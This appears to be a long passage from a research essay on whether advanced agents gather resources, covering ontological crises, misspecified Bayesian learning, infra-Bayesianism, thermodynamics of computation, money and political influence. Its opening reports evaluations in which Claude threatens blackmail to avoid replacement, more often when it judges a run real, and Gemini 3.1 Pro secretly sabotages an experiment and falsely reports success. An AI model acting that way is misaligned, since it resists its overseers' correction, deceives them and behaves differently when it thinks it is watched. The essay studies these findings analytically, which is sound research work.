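This is a large difference, but the researchers didn't assign the beliefs at random. Claude sorted the runs itself, and whatever made it call a run real may also have made it more likely to blackmail. It also may not have believed what it said. These runs must have differed in some other way from the ones behind the 96 percent figure, because no mixture of 55 and 6.5 percent averages 96. The scenarios gave a model little choice but to accept replacement or attempt blackmail, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a model would do this at work. A critic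 who writes as nostalgebraist made the scenario more realistic and found, to his surprise, that Claude Opus 4 still misbehaved very often.

The figures also don't show why a belief in testing might reduce blackmail. A threat would be useless in a test, where there is nobody to blackmail, but that alone gives a model little reason to hold back if it isn't sure it is being tested, as the first row of the table illustrates. Claude might have expected a penalty, worked out what the testers wanted, or been confident enough that it was in a test to ignore the possibility that it wasn't.

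*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found no comparable drop. It reports that Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but describes other failures. In one scenario, an AI research agent objects to an experiment that its team has decided to run. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file so that the experiment would do nothing, then reported that the experiment had succeeded. In 12 of its 20 runs, the model mentioned that it might be in an evaluation. It committed covert sabotage in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, a difference that Lynch and colleagues consider weak evidence in either direction.

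## What happens to resources when an agent replaces its picture of the world

Defenders of all four views assume that the agent can tell how good an outcome would be in each world it considers. An agent may lose this ability when it replaces its ontology, as de Blanc (2011) pointed out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If its world model changes to a quantum one, atoms are no longer basic objects and may not appear in the model at all. The agent then cannot check whether any state of the world satisfies its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and the agent has to resolve it before it can plan.

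An agent could avoid the crisis by caring only about what it perceives, since its sensors stay the same when its model changes. AIXI does this by maximizing a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent want it to change the world, and the agent might manipulate the signal instead. He looks for a systematic way to translate the old goal into the new model.

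### From four cells to five

His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent observes something that depends on that state. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each move between states. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state. Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 the new one.

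The translation is a map φ from each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The agent scores a new state by the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it. To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a second map, φ⁻¹, that goes the other way, and chooses the pair so that each model can predict the other as accurately as possible:

- φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ and φ T₁ˣ φ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ, for every action x
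- A₀ φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀

The first condition means that the agent can predict what x does in the new model by translating the new model's state into the old model, applying x there and translating the result back. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. He then minimizes the total divergence.

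De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to be at the right end, but it then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random mappings between the two corridors and improved them in small steps. In the best of ten runs, it matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and divided the middle cell about equally between the old second and third cells. The goal therefore carries over, with a utility of 1 for the cell at the right end and 0 for the others.

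Another goal might carry over less neatly. Under the same map, an agent that wanted to stand in the second cell from the left would assign a utility of 1 to the new second cell and about 0.5 to the middle cell. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. It also requires the agent to keep the same sensors and possible actions.

### What the agent can recalculate

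The agent has to translate its final goal because the new model describes only what exists and what happens, not what to want. It doesn't have to translate instrumental values, because once it has a utility function for the new model, it can work out what each resource would help it achieve. For example, an agent that finds itself in a world without combustion can work out coal's value from what coal does there, without translating the old value.

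But the agent can't go back and gather different resources. It may carry a stock over at its old value, revalue it, or find it stranded, meaning the stock no longer helps with the goal. An extension of de Blanc's corridor, not found in his paper, illustrates this. Suppose the agent starts at the left end, each move uses up one pass, and reaching the right end is worth 1.

| Passes held | Value with four cells | Value with five cells |
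|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

If each pass allows one move, an agent needs three passes to get from the first cell of a four-cell corridor to the last. If the corridor turns out to have five cells, the agent's goal and what each pass does are unchanged, but three passes are worthless without a fourth. An agent with three passes had no use for another under its old model, but should now trade almost anything for one. An agent that already had four passes loses none of their value when its model changes.

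The agent's options depend on when it finds out about the extra cell. It can't see the cell from a distance, so the first sign comes after its third move, when it expects to see the right end and doesn't. By then it has used all its passes. If passes are sold only at the left end, it is stuck one step short of its goal. If it had found out before setting off, it could have bought a fourth pass or sold its three to somebody who still believed there were four cells.

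### When the goal is mistranslated

The agent can recalculate the value of its passes correctly only if it has translated its goal correctly. De Blanc mentions, as a less plausible alternative, that the agent might decide to stand one step from the right end because the corridor is longer than it expected. Three passes would then keep their full value and a fourth would add nothing. If the agent confused the two ends, it would already be where it wanted to be, and its passes would be worthless.

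The right translation seems clear in the corridor example. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) observes that writers on the subject tend to choose examples where it is fairly obvious what people would want. Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) considers harder ones, starting with a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot's utility function takes a list of everyday objects as input. When a prankster gives the robot a world model based on particle physics, the utility function can't process the new input and the robot crashes. It then has no use for coins or for anything that would help it find them.

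Dai thinks human goals also refer to a simple model, which contains the self, other people and "dumb matter". In that model, pain is like a label attached to a person, and nothing in physics looks like such a label. He suggests that people avoid a crisis by keeping the old model and consulting physics only when it improves a prediction. A commenter on his post says that learning apples are made of atoms has never made it hard for him to eat them. Apples keep their value because they keep their place in the old model and still do what people expected them to do.

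Dai doubts that this will keep working if people can have huge numbers of copies or merge into group minds. A selfish person saves money for whoever counts as herself in her model of the world. If she had a thousand copies, she would have to decide whether the money in a copy's account was hers before she could value it. Kulveit (2025), in *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology*, expects that AI systems might pick up a narrow human concept of self, tied to a single running instance, although they don't need one. A selfish system with that concept would have much more reason to protect the particular computer it was running on than one that identified with all its copies.

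A change of world model that barely affects an agent's goals can still make its stored resources worthless. Dai doesn't count losing faith in God as a severe crisis, because people and matter remain in the model as before. A believer who has stored up merit for an afterlife may therefore have few goals to translate into the new model, but the merit is now worthless. Another commenter argues that the believer's priorities may change too. Someone who puts avoiding God's displeasure above everything else has in effect ignored all lesser concerns. Without God, only those concerns remain, and they may call for different resources.

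A failed translation can also direct an agent's efforts outside the world we know. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, posed the problem of specifying an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. In a failed attempt described in a related article, *Ontology identification*, the agent values carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and all its hypotheses are universes made of classical atoms. When experiments reveal quantum physics, the agent has no quantum hypothesis to adopt, so its simplest remaining explanation is that a giant computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the agent sees. It then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer. A truckload of carbon here could still become diamond, but the agent has no use for it unless the carbon can somehow help it affect the universe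 outside.

The natural translation would be to count any nucleus with six protons as carbon. According to the article, nobody has a formula that would make an agent find such translations in general. The agent would also have to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, still counts. Any carbon-14 it had stockpiled would keep or lose its value depending on that decision, and no experiment could show which answer was right.

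Until the agent settles on how to translate its goal into the new model, it is in much the same position as an outsider who doesn't know that goal, so it has a reason to keep resources that would serve several possible goals. An agent in the corridor that thought its goal was equally likely to be the right end or the cell just before that end would value a fourth pass at 0.5. This reason to keep resources depends on the agent having some goal when the crisis is over. Dai takes seriously the possibility that human values have no principled translation, in which case saving resources while waiting for one would achieve nothing.

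### When every model is wrong

De Blanc's agent replaces a false model with a true one, but an agent may never have a true model to adopt. A learning problem is non-realizable if none of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. Gelb (2025) argues in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that this is the realistic case. The world contains the agent, so an exact model of the world would have to be more complex than the agent using it. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) make a similar point in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* about environments that contain other agents at least as powerful as the learner.

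An agent whose hypotheses are all wrong will tend to settle on the least inaccurate one if it updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the agent's probabilities end up confined to a particular set of hypotheses, even if the model is wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed for a broad class of models that the probability concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 40 percent or 70 percent of the time. The divergence is about 0.020 for the first and 0.087 for the second, so after enough tosses the agent will be almost certain that the figure is 40 percent.

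Berk's set can contain several hypotheses, and he gave an example in which the probabilities never settle down. The same happens with the coin if the two possibilities are a 40 and a 60 percent chance of heads, which are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60 percent by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. When the agent has seen ten more heads than tails, the odds are about 58 to 1 for 60 percent. When it has seen ten more tails than heads, they are the same for 40 percent, and over a long enough series the agent will go back and forth between the two. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, found conditions that rule this out. Where those conditions don't hold, an agent could keep trading one stock for another. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, note that the actions of an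 agent with a wrong model sometimes don't converge either.

The least inaccurate hypothesis isn't always a good one. Gelb describes an agent that assumes coin tosses are independent and have a fixed bias. If heads and tails alternate, the agent comes to give each a probability of about one-half, which is a reasonable approximation. If the coin instead gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the agent is wrong for longer and longer stretches. At the end of each run, it gives a probability of about two-thirds to the side that has just come up, but the next run consists entirely of the other side.

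A resource can look useful in all of an agent's models and still fail if the models share an error. Suppose the agent in the corridor considers only lengths of two, three and four cells, and believes that one look in ten is misleading. Every morning it gets three passes and starts again from the left end. When it reaches the third cell and sees no end there, a corridor of four cells becomes nine times as likely as one of three. After ten such days, the agent is almost certain that the corridor has four cells.

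On its third move each day, the agent expects to see the right end of the corridor but sees no end. All three hypotheses make this observation equally unlikely, so the agent doesn't change its beliefs and treats the observation as another misleading look. Every day it stops one cell short of its goal and believes it has reached it. Its three passes are worth 1 in every world on its list, and so under any prior over those worlds, but they are worth nothing in the actual corridor. Good's theorem doesn't protect the agent, because its guarantee holds only under the agent's own prior.

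### How much to hold in reserve

An agent that averages over its models will hold an extra unit if the chance of needing it, multiplied by what it would then be worth, exceeds the utility lost in getting it. If getting a fourth pass lowers utility by 0.2, such an agent should get one only if it gives five cells a probability above 20 percent. An agent that judges every plan by the worst world it considers possible should get the pass however unlikely the fifth cell is, because the worst result is 0 without the pass and 0.8 with it.

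Choosing for the worst case wouldn't have helped the agent that had considered only corridors of up to four cells. The longest of these takes three passes, so the agent would see no more use for a fourth pass than an averaging agent would.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy developed with a collaborator who writes as Diffractor, deals with this by making the hypotheses less specific. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy (2020), in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, explain that an agent that can't learn the whole truth about its environment may still learn some property of it, such as that every other digit in a sequence is 0. A hypothesis can state that property and leave everything else open. Kosoy and Pathak define the value of a hypothesis h as:

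V_h = max over x of [min over P in h(x) of E(r(x, y))]

The agent chooses an action x, and h(x) is the set of probability distributions over outcomes that h allows for that action. An imagined opponent then picks the distribution P from h(x) that minimizes the expected value of the reward r. If the agent knows h and h allows the actual environment, it can get an expected reward of at least V_h.

The agent can sometimes learn which hypothesis to use. Kosoy and Pathak study a case in which the rewards and the constraints on outcomes are linear, and they describe a reasonably fast program for it. Over T rounds, the program's total reward falls short of T times the guaranteed value by an amount that grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. They also show that slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so probably no fast program can solve them.

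The size of the reserve now depends on what the hypothesis leaves open. The table shows what a worst-case agent should do if it has three passes and must buy any more before it sets off, at 0.2 each.

| Cells the corridor might have | Extra passes needed in the worst case | Extra passes to buy | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 4 to 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 4 to 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
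| 4 or more | No number is enough | 0 | 0 |

As the range of possible corridors widens, the agent at first buys more passes. Once the passes needed to guarantee reaching the end would cost more than reaching it is worth, the agent buys none. A worst-case agent that thinks the world might be very different from its models may therefore hold fewer resources than one that expects only a small difference.

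An infra-Bayesian agent can also give ordinary probabilities to several vague hypotheses and assume the worst only within each. Suppose it gives 70 percent to "exactly four cells" and 30 percent to "four or five". Three passes are worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0, or 0.7, and four are worth 1 − 0.2, or 0.8, so it should buy the fourth. If "four or five" had a probability of 10 percent, three passes would be worth 0.9, and it should not buy the fourth. The threshold is 20 percent, the same as for the averaging agent, so the decision still depends on the prior.

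*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) compared an averaging agent with a worst-case agent in a game with two levers. One lever gives a reward 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, but in risky worlds the player sometimes loses 1,000 by pulling the better lever. When 99 percent of worlds were risky, an averaging agent whose prior put the share at 1 percent had a catastrophe rate of 65 percent and a median loss of about 610 relative to the best policy. The worst-case agent had a catastrophe rate of 4 percent and a median loss of 9.6, and an averaging agent with the right prior did just as well. When only 1 percent of worlds were risky, the worst-case agent had no catastrophes, but its median loss was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for an averaging agent with the right prior.

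Every agent's list included both kinds of world, so the game tested wrong probabilities, not a shared error. In another game, Aryal and colleagues let the chances of a payout change unpredictably within fixed limits. Their worst-case agent always chose the lever with the higher minimum chance of a payout, and would have kept choosing it even if the other lever had repeatedly paid more. An agent like this wouldn't run down a reserve just because it had never needed it.

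Choosing by the worst case also affects whether an agent spends what it has. In Gelb's example, a predictor asks Bob one of two yes-or-no questions. Bob thinks each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. He wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong, so he bets. The predictor can foresee his answers and picks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob would answer both correctly only a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents a round and will eventually use up any savings. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, allows for every way the predictor might choose its questions, so she refuses to bet and keeps her money. If the questions were chosen at random, however, Bob would gain an average of 5 cents a round and Ingrid would gain nothing.

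## What compute, money and influence each depend on

Ingrid keeps her money by refusing to bet, but this helps her only if somebody will accept the money when she wants to spend it. Compute and influence also depend on facts like this. By listing the facts a resource depends on, we can work out in which worlds it would fail. People with the same evidence can still disagree about what a resource is worth, as in the disputed cases below.

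### Compute and energy

A computer has to hold each 0 and 1 steady until the next step, so it needs physical laws that let some arrangements of matter stay unchanged. Our own laws allow this only for a while. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) describes two ways a stored bit can flip. Heat can push it over the barrier between its two states, or it can tunnel through the barrier by a quantum effect. Colder and heavier bits flip less often, but over about 10⁶⁵ years even solid matter flows like a liquid.

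A computer also needs energy that can do work, which rules out heat that has nowhere colder to flow. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy a computer must give off as heat to erase one bit:

E = kT ln 2

T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin, and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the bound is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the radiation left over from the early universe, it is about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules, so one joule could erase 111 times as many bits.

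The bound applies to erasing, and a computer can do most of its work without erasing anything by keeping every intermediate result, copying out the answer, and then running backwards to its starting state. But it can't avoid erasure altogether, because stored bits sometimes go wrong, and correcting them produces a record of the errors that the computer must eventually erase to make room for more.

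More computation is also valuable only if it helps with something the agent wants to do. No amount of it will predict a fair coin, and on some problems even a large increase helps only a little. For example, each bit added to a password doubles the number of combinations an agent has to try if it searches through all of them, so 10³⁰ times as much computation would let it crack passwords only about 100 bits longer.

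### Waiting for the universe to cool

Sandberg and colleagues think a civilization could increase the amount of computation it can do by a factor of 10³⁰ by waiting. The background radiation cools as the universe expands, so a joule of energy can erase more and more bits. To compute as much as possible, a civilization should therefore gather matter and energy early, then do almost nothing until the universe is much colder. They call this aestivation, a word for sleeping through a hot season, and offer it as a possible reason why we see no aliens.

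The universe will stop cooling in about 1.4 trillion years, at 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, because an expanding universe like ours has a faint radiation of its own that never gets colder. Converting the Earth entirely into energy at that point would power more computation than converting the whole observable universe today. A civilization waiting for lower temperatures therefore has a reason to start computing eventually. If the universe cooled forever, the civilization would always do better by waiting a little longer.

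A real civilization would probably gain less. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that further cooling no longer reduces errors below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, which the universe will reach in about 270 billion years, so that might be a sensible time to start computing. Heat also escapes so slowly at the very lowest temperature that a civilization the size of a supercluster of galaxies would need about 100 quadrillion years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit.

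Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that this argument gets the thermodynamics wrong. Erasing a random bit moves its entropy, or disorder, somewhere else. Landauer's formula gives the energy needed to move that entropy into surroundings at temperature T, and Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that all the entropy must go into the background radiation. But today's universe is full of matter that is far from its maximum entropy and can absorb more. Bennett and colleagues call this remaining capacity negentropy, and one bit of it can erase one bit of error whatever the temperature of the background radiation.

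For example, an engine running on the temperature difference between a litre of water at 80 degrees Celsius and a litre at 20 can power a machine that erases bits and puts their entropy into the cooler litre. By the time both litres are at 50 degrees, the machine can have erased about 3.8 × 10²⁴ bits. That number doesn't depend on the temperature of outer space, so nobody could erase more bits with the same water by waiting a trillion years for space to cool.

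According to Bennett and colleagues, a civilization that does this gives up nothing it could have used later, because the entropy stays in matter it controls. It "eats the seed corn" only if it lets entropy escape into the background while the background is still warm. Waiting starts to pay only when the civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference within it. It then has a uniform stock of matter at temperature T_R under a sky at temperature T, and the most bits it can erase is:

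N = (C / (k ln 2)) · (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

C is the heat capacity of the matter. If the matter is 100 times as warm as the sky, the second bracket is about 94. If the civilization waits until the sky is ten times colder, the bracket is about 992. A civilization that used every small temperature difference as soon as it appeared would get the first 94 and almost nothing afterwards, because its matter would cool along with the sky.

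Even then, the civilization could put off waiting. It could fill an insulated container with background radiation and use that as the cold side of its engine, which would again keep the entropy under its control. It could repeat this as long as it had matter within reach.

Sandberg and colleagues had noticed that an ordered stock of something other than energy could be used for erasure, but thought that making one would take work unless a civilization found it "naturally untapped". Bennett and colleagues reply, in effect, that untapped stocks are everywhere. They built their own model of the effect because the original paper doesn't contain one, although Sandberg confirmed that their summary of the argument was fair. They also warn that a more realistic cosmology might invalidate the late-stage calculations on both sides. Their main objection is more secure, since it requires only the second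 law of thermodynamics and the fact that the universe isn't yet at one temperature.

Sandberg et al. and Bennett et al. both accept Landauer's principle and expect the universe to cool, but they disagree about how much energy is worth now compared with later. A civilization persuaded by Sandberg et al. would value a joule today at 10⁻³⁰ of a joule in the far future, while one persuaded by Bennett et al. would expect a unit of negentropy to allow the same number of bit erasures now as later.

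The two civilizations would still gather much the same resources. Sandberg and colleagues expect a civilization to expand briefly before the wait, to gather enough raw materials. Bennett and colleagues think the cooling sky is an extra reason to take control of matter, including matter that is useless now. The two groups disagree about when to use these resources.

### Computing on a host

In a simulation, all computation runs on a host computer outside it. Landauer's bound applies inside only if the simulators wrote it into the rules, and a simulated power station adds nothing to the host's hardware. If the host uses 1,000 operations to produce each simulated operation, and its owners limit it to 10²⁰ in total, the inhabitants get at most 10¹⁷ operations, however many data centres they build.

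Inhabitants of a simulation wouldn't notice if the computer running it slowed down, because their clocks and thoughts would slow down too. But if that computer could do only a fixed total amount of computation, each new data centre they built would bring the end of their world closer. An inhabitant with a quick calculation to do could still use all the compute available, but one who wanted the world to last a long time might be better off with less.

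### What makes money worth having

Money depends more on people than on physics. Levinstein and Rushing suggest that an AI system with no body might want humans around to trade with, and money would help the system only if those humans accepted it. A seller accepts money because she expects somebody else to accept it from her later. She also relies on institutions, such as a central bank that doesn't print too much and courts that make a bank return her deposit. The money is also useless to her unless somebody is selling something she wants.

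Zimbabwe's dollar shows what happens when people lose that expectation. By official figures, prices were rising at an annual rate of 231 million percent in July 2008. The central bank issued a 100-trillion-dollar note in January 2009, but within months people were doing business in US dollars and South African rand. In 2015 the bank offered to buy back what was left, at a flat US$5 for any account holding up to 175 quadrillion Zimbabwe dollars and US$1 per 35 quadrillion for larger ones. The currency failed even though the central bank, the courts and the commercial banks all survived.

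Money can also survive without the institution that issued it. Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, gave an example from Iraq in a 2004 lecture. In 1993 the government in Baghdad withdrew its old 25-dinar notes, called Swiss dinars because the printing plates came from Switzerland. The Kurdish north, which Baghdad no longer controlled, kept using them. No government backed the notes, but nobody could print more of them. When Iraq got a new currency after the 2003 invasion, holders received 150 new dinars for each Swiss dinar, but only one for each dinar that Saddam Hussein's government had continued to print. Before then, part of the Swiss dinar's value came from the hope that a later government would honour it. Acceptance therefore seems to matter more than present enforcement, though people's guesses about future institutions affect what they will accept.

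Money also depends on people expecting to be able to spend it later. If everyone knew that the world would end on Friday, nobody would work for cash on Friday, so nobody would have a reason to take cash on Thursday, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to today. Real people might not reason that far, but in a simulation whose inhabitants knew its closing date, money could become worthless well before the simulation closed. An uncertain end date does less damage, because someone who takes payment today will probably still have time to spend it.

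### Capital after advanced AI

OpenAI warned investors in its for-profit company that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world", and advised them to think of an investment as something like a donation. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the company defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The warning covers at least two possibilities: that nobody will honour investors' claims, or that everybody will have so much that being richer hardly matters.

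L Rudolf L, a blogger, argued almost the opposite in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024). He points out that money is currently bad at buying results. A rich person who wants a great scientific discovery has to find people capable of making one, and can't easily recognize them without having some of their skill. Many of the best people also care about other things more than pay. If AI systems could do the same work, the rich person could buy the ability directly and pay for more copies to get more done. Meanwhile, most people would lose the one thing they have to sell, their labour. Rudolf expects that outsiders would find it much harder to rise, and that states would have less reason to look after citizens whose work they no longer needed.

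*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that Thomas Piketty, whose 2014 book predicted that wealth would keep concentrating, was probably wrong about the past but may be right about the future. Until now, adding machines has made workers relatively scarcer, which pushed up wages and held down the return on each machine. This check on inequality disappears if machines can do the workers' jobs.

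A standard formula from economics makes the condition precise. Let a be the share of income that goes to the owners of capital at the start, and let x be how many times capital per worker has grown since then. Their new share is:

a · x^ρ / (a · x^ρ + 1 − a), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily capital can replace labour. If capital owners start with 40 percent of income and capital per worker rises a hundredfold, their share falls to less than 1 percent when σ is 0.5 and rises to 87 percent when σ is 2. When σ is 2, wages still grow to 4.6 times their old level, but income from capital grows to 46 times. If machines could replace workers completely, wages might not grow at all, because no employer would pay a person more than the price of a machine that did the same job.

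Trammell and Patel conclude that without heavy taxes on capital, probably coordinated between countries, nearly everything would end up with whoever owned the most at the start or invested most successfully. Their conclusion depends on σ staying high across the whole economy. If people keep wanting human carers, teachers and musicians, and spend more of their income on them as everything else gets cheaper, labour will keep a larger share.

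Another objection is that ownership might not survive. In *Dos Capital* (2026), thezvi replies that the essay assumes that humans will stay in control of AI systems far more capable than they are, and that property rights will carry on as before. A share certificate is a claim that courts and police enforce. If AI systems ran the courts and the police, they would have to choose to keep honouring the claims of people who could no longer force them to. A government could also seize the data centres, as governments have seized oil fields. Owning the machines directly wouldn't solve this, because the owner would still need a way to keep them.

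OpenAI's warning and Rudolf's prediction are therefore compatible. Rudolf describes a world where claims hold and AI does the work, and the warning allows for other worlds too. The saver who wants to protect a forest could spend $1,000 on that now or invest it. If she thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that anyone will honour her shares, but that they would then be worth ten times as much, she expects $2,000 from investing, so the warning alone gives her no reason to spend the money now. But machines can't make more land. If the same growth makes land ten times more expensive, she can expect her investment to protect only a fifth as much forest as $1,000 would today.

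### Who can be moved, and by what

Influence is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. It depends on there being someone whose behaviour can change and who needs or fears something the agent controls. A baker who spends very little on yeast may still do almost anything for the only yeast supplier in town, because she can't make bread without yeast. If a second supplier opens, the first loses most of its influence, even though it has as much yeast as before. If the baker is the supplier's only customer, she also has influence over the supplier.

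Influence depends as much on the other person's values as on the agent's possessions. *Power analysis* (Guzzini, 2010) retells the example of a sentry who points a gun at an intruder and orders him to halt. If the intruder stops, the gun may not be the reason, since he may be a soldier who obeys sentries out of habit. If he keeps walking and the sentry shoots him, the threat has failed, and if he came wanting to die, he has used the sentry for his own purpose. Someone who knew only about the gun couldn't tell which of the two had power over the other.

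In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), the political scientist David Baldwin applied this idea to states. When a country with great resources failed to get its way, as the United States had in Vietnam, he thought observers had often misjudged its power by assuming that what works in one situation works in another. In his phrase, the loser "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". He thought this happened more often than the usual explanation, that the country lacked the skill or the will to use its resources.

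His examples are mostly military. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons may deter a nuclear attack, but they couldn't rescue the *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship that North Korea seized in 1968. Nuclear weapons wouldn't help an American get elected secretary-general of the United Nations, and might hurt his chances. A candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would lose. Military strength also didn't protect American foreign policy from the effects of the Arab oil embargo of 1973. The value of raw materials depends on circumstances too. Oil and uranium gave nobody power before the nineteenth century because people had no use for them then.

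Baldwin therefore wanted analysts to specify who was trying to get whom to do what before they called anything a resource. An architect can't judge whether he has enough materials until he knows whether he is building a birdhouse or a cathedral. Baldwin accepted that some resources work in more situations than others, and he expected money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises to rank high. But he thought nothing in politics comes close to doing what money does in a market, where it makes it easy to exchange an oil field for a factory.

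Robert Art disputed this view of military power in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force* (1996). He agreed that it is less versatile than money but thought it is more useful in other areas than Baldwin allowed, through either spillover or linkage. As an example of spillover, the security that American forces gave Western Europe and Japan during the Cold War made it easier for countries that had recently been at war to open their markets to each other. Linkage is when a state offers or withholds protection to get something unrelated to defence. Baldwin and Art resumed the argument in *Force, fungibility, and influence* (1999) and *Force and fungibility reconsidered* (1999).

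The oil trade shows how hard it is to prove a link between military and financial power. In 1974, months after the oil embargo, the United States and Saudi Arabia signed an agreement on economic and military cooperation. SUERF, a European forum on money and finance, describes a bargain in which the Saudis priced their oil in dollars and put their surplus into US government bonds in return for US military protection. If that is right, the US turned military strength into a financial advantage. But Norrlof (2024) notes that it is very controversial whether the arrangement began as such an exchange. A country that sells oil worldwide has reasons to want dollars even without military protection.

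Even if there was a bargain, it doesn't refute Baldwin. The United States could get something in return for military protection because Saudi Arabia's rulers wanted it, and a government that felt safe would have given nothing for the same protection. The bargain would support Art's weaker claim that a strong military gives a state something to offer in many negotiations that aren't about war, because many governments don't feel safe.

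Guzzini sides mostly with Baldwin, and says that research has made high fungibility look very doubtful. He also cites the French scholar Raymond Aron, who objected that economists can compare different aims on one scale because real markets already measure them in money, while politics has no such scale. Defenders of the older view answered that diplomats do compare countries' power, so politics differs from economics only in degree. Guzzini replies that any such comparison is a convention, which works only as long as the diplomats agree on it. The value of money also rests on a convention, which broke down in Zimbabwe, but far more people keep to it in far more places.

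Baldwin's approach also has a drawback. Guzzini points out that an analyst who has to study the parties' values and circumstances before naming any resource may end up unable to predict anything. Baldwin, following Harold and Margaret Sprout, responds by dropping the situations too unlikely to matter, such as a war between the United States and Canada, and studying the rest. That works well when people roughly agree on what is unlikely. An agent that doesn't know whether its world contains other agents, or whether they need anything, has no such agreement to start from.

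People who hold high office can't set it aside while they do something else, as they usually can with money. Levinstein and Rushing observe that most people would accept an easy $10 million but many would avoid becoming president of the United States. A president can affect carbon emissions or the national culture, but would struggle to play professional baseball or stay out of the news.

### Five worlds compared

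The table applies these conditions to five worlds, assuming that the agent exists, can act and has the same goal in each. Money and influence both lose their value in a world with no other agents, so holding some of each does not protect an agent against that possibility. Compute keeps its value there but is the most exposed of the three to a change in physics. An agent could lose all its machines in a world where other agents still existed and still owed it debts.

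| World | Compute and energy | Money | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Useful for problems that more computation helps to solve | Useful while others accept it and sell what the agent wants | Useful over those who need or fear something the agent controls |
| Without other agents | Still useful, though the agent must run and repair everything itself | Worthless, except as metal or paper | Impossible |
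| With different physics | Useless unless bits stay stable and the new laws leave some usable energy; old machines may not run | Useful if other agents, and some record of who owns what, survive the change | Useful if other agents survive and still need what the agent controls |
| Simulated and short-lived | Useful for quick tasks, within what the host supplies | Good for spending and poor for saving; may lose all value if people know the closing date | Useful at once, but promises of later rewards lose their force if people expect the end |
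| Without money | Still useful, but the agent must build it, barter for it or take it | Worthless unless the agent can persuade others to start using it | Still useful, through favours, threats and loyalty |

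## What this means for predicting that advanced agents will gather resources

The table supports the claim that each of the five worlds has some resource useful to the agent, provided that other agents survive the change of physics. It does not support the stronger claim that a single resource is useful in every world, because none of the three works in all five.

### One resource everywhere, or some resource everywhere

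Two more changes to the rules of the Bit Universe show what an observer can predict from each claim. As before, the agent wants to fill region G, which starts as 1, 1, 0, 0, with 1s. It is indifferent to region H, which starts as 1, 0, 1, 0, and it has no energy. The agent can get energy only by burning 0s in world P and only by burning 1s in world Q. Filling G takes two units of energy in either world, so the agent burns both of H's 0s in world P and both of its 1s in world Q.

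Each world has a useful fuel, but neither fuel works in both. An observer who doesn't know which world the agent is in can predict that it will burn whatever fuel works there, but not which bits will disappear. If one fuel had worked in both worlds, she could have named it in advance.

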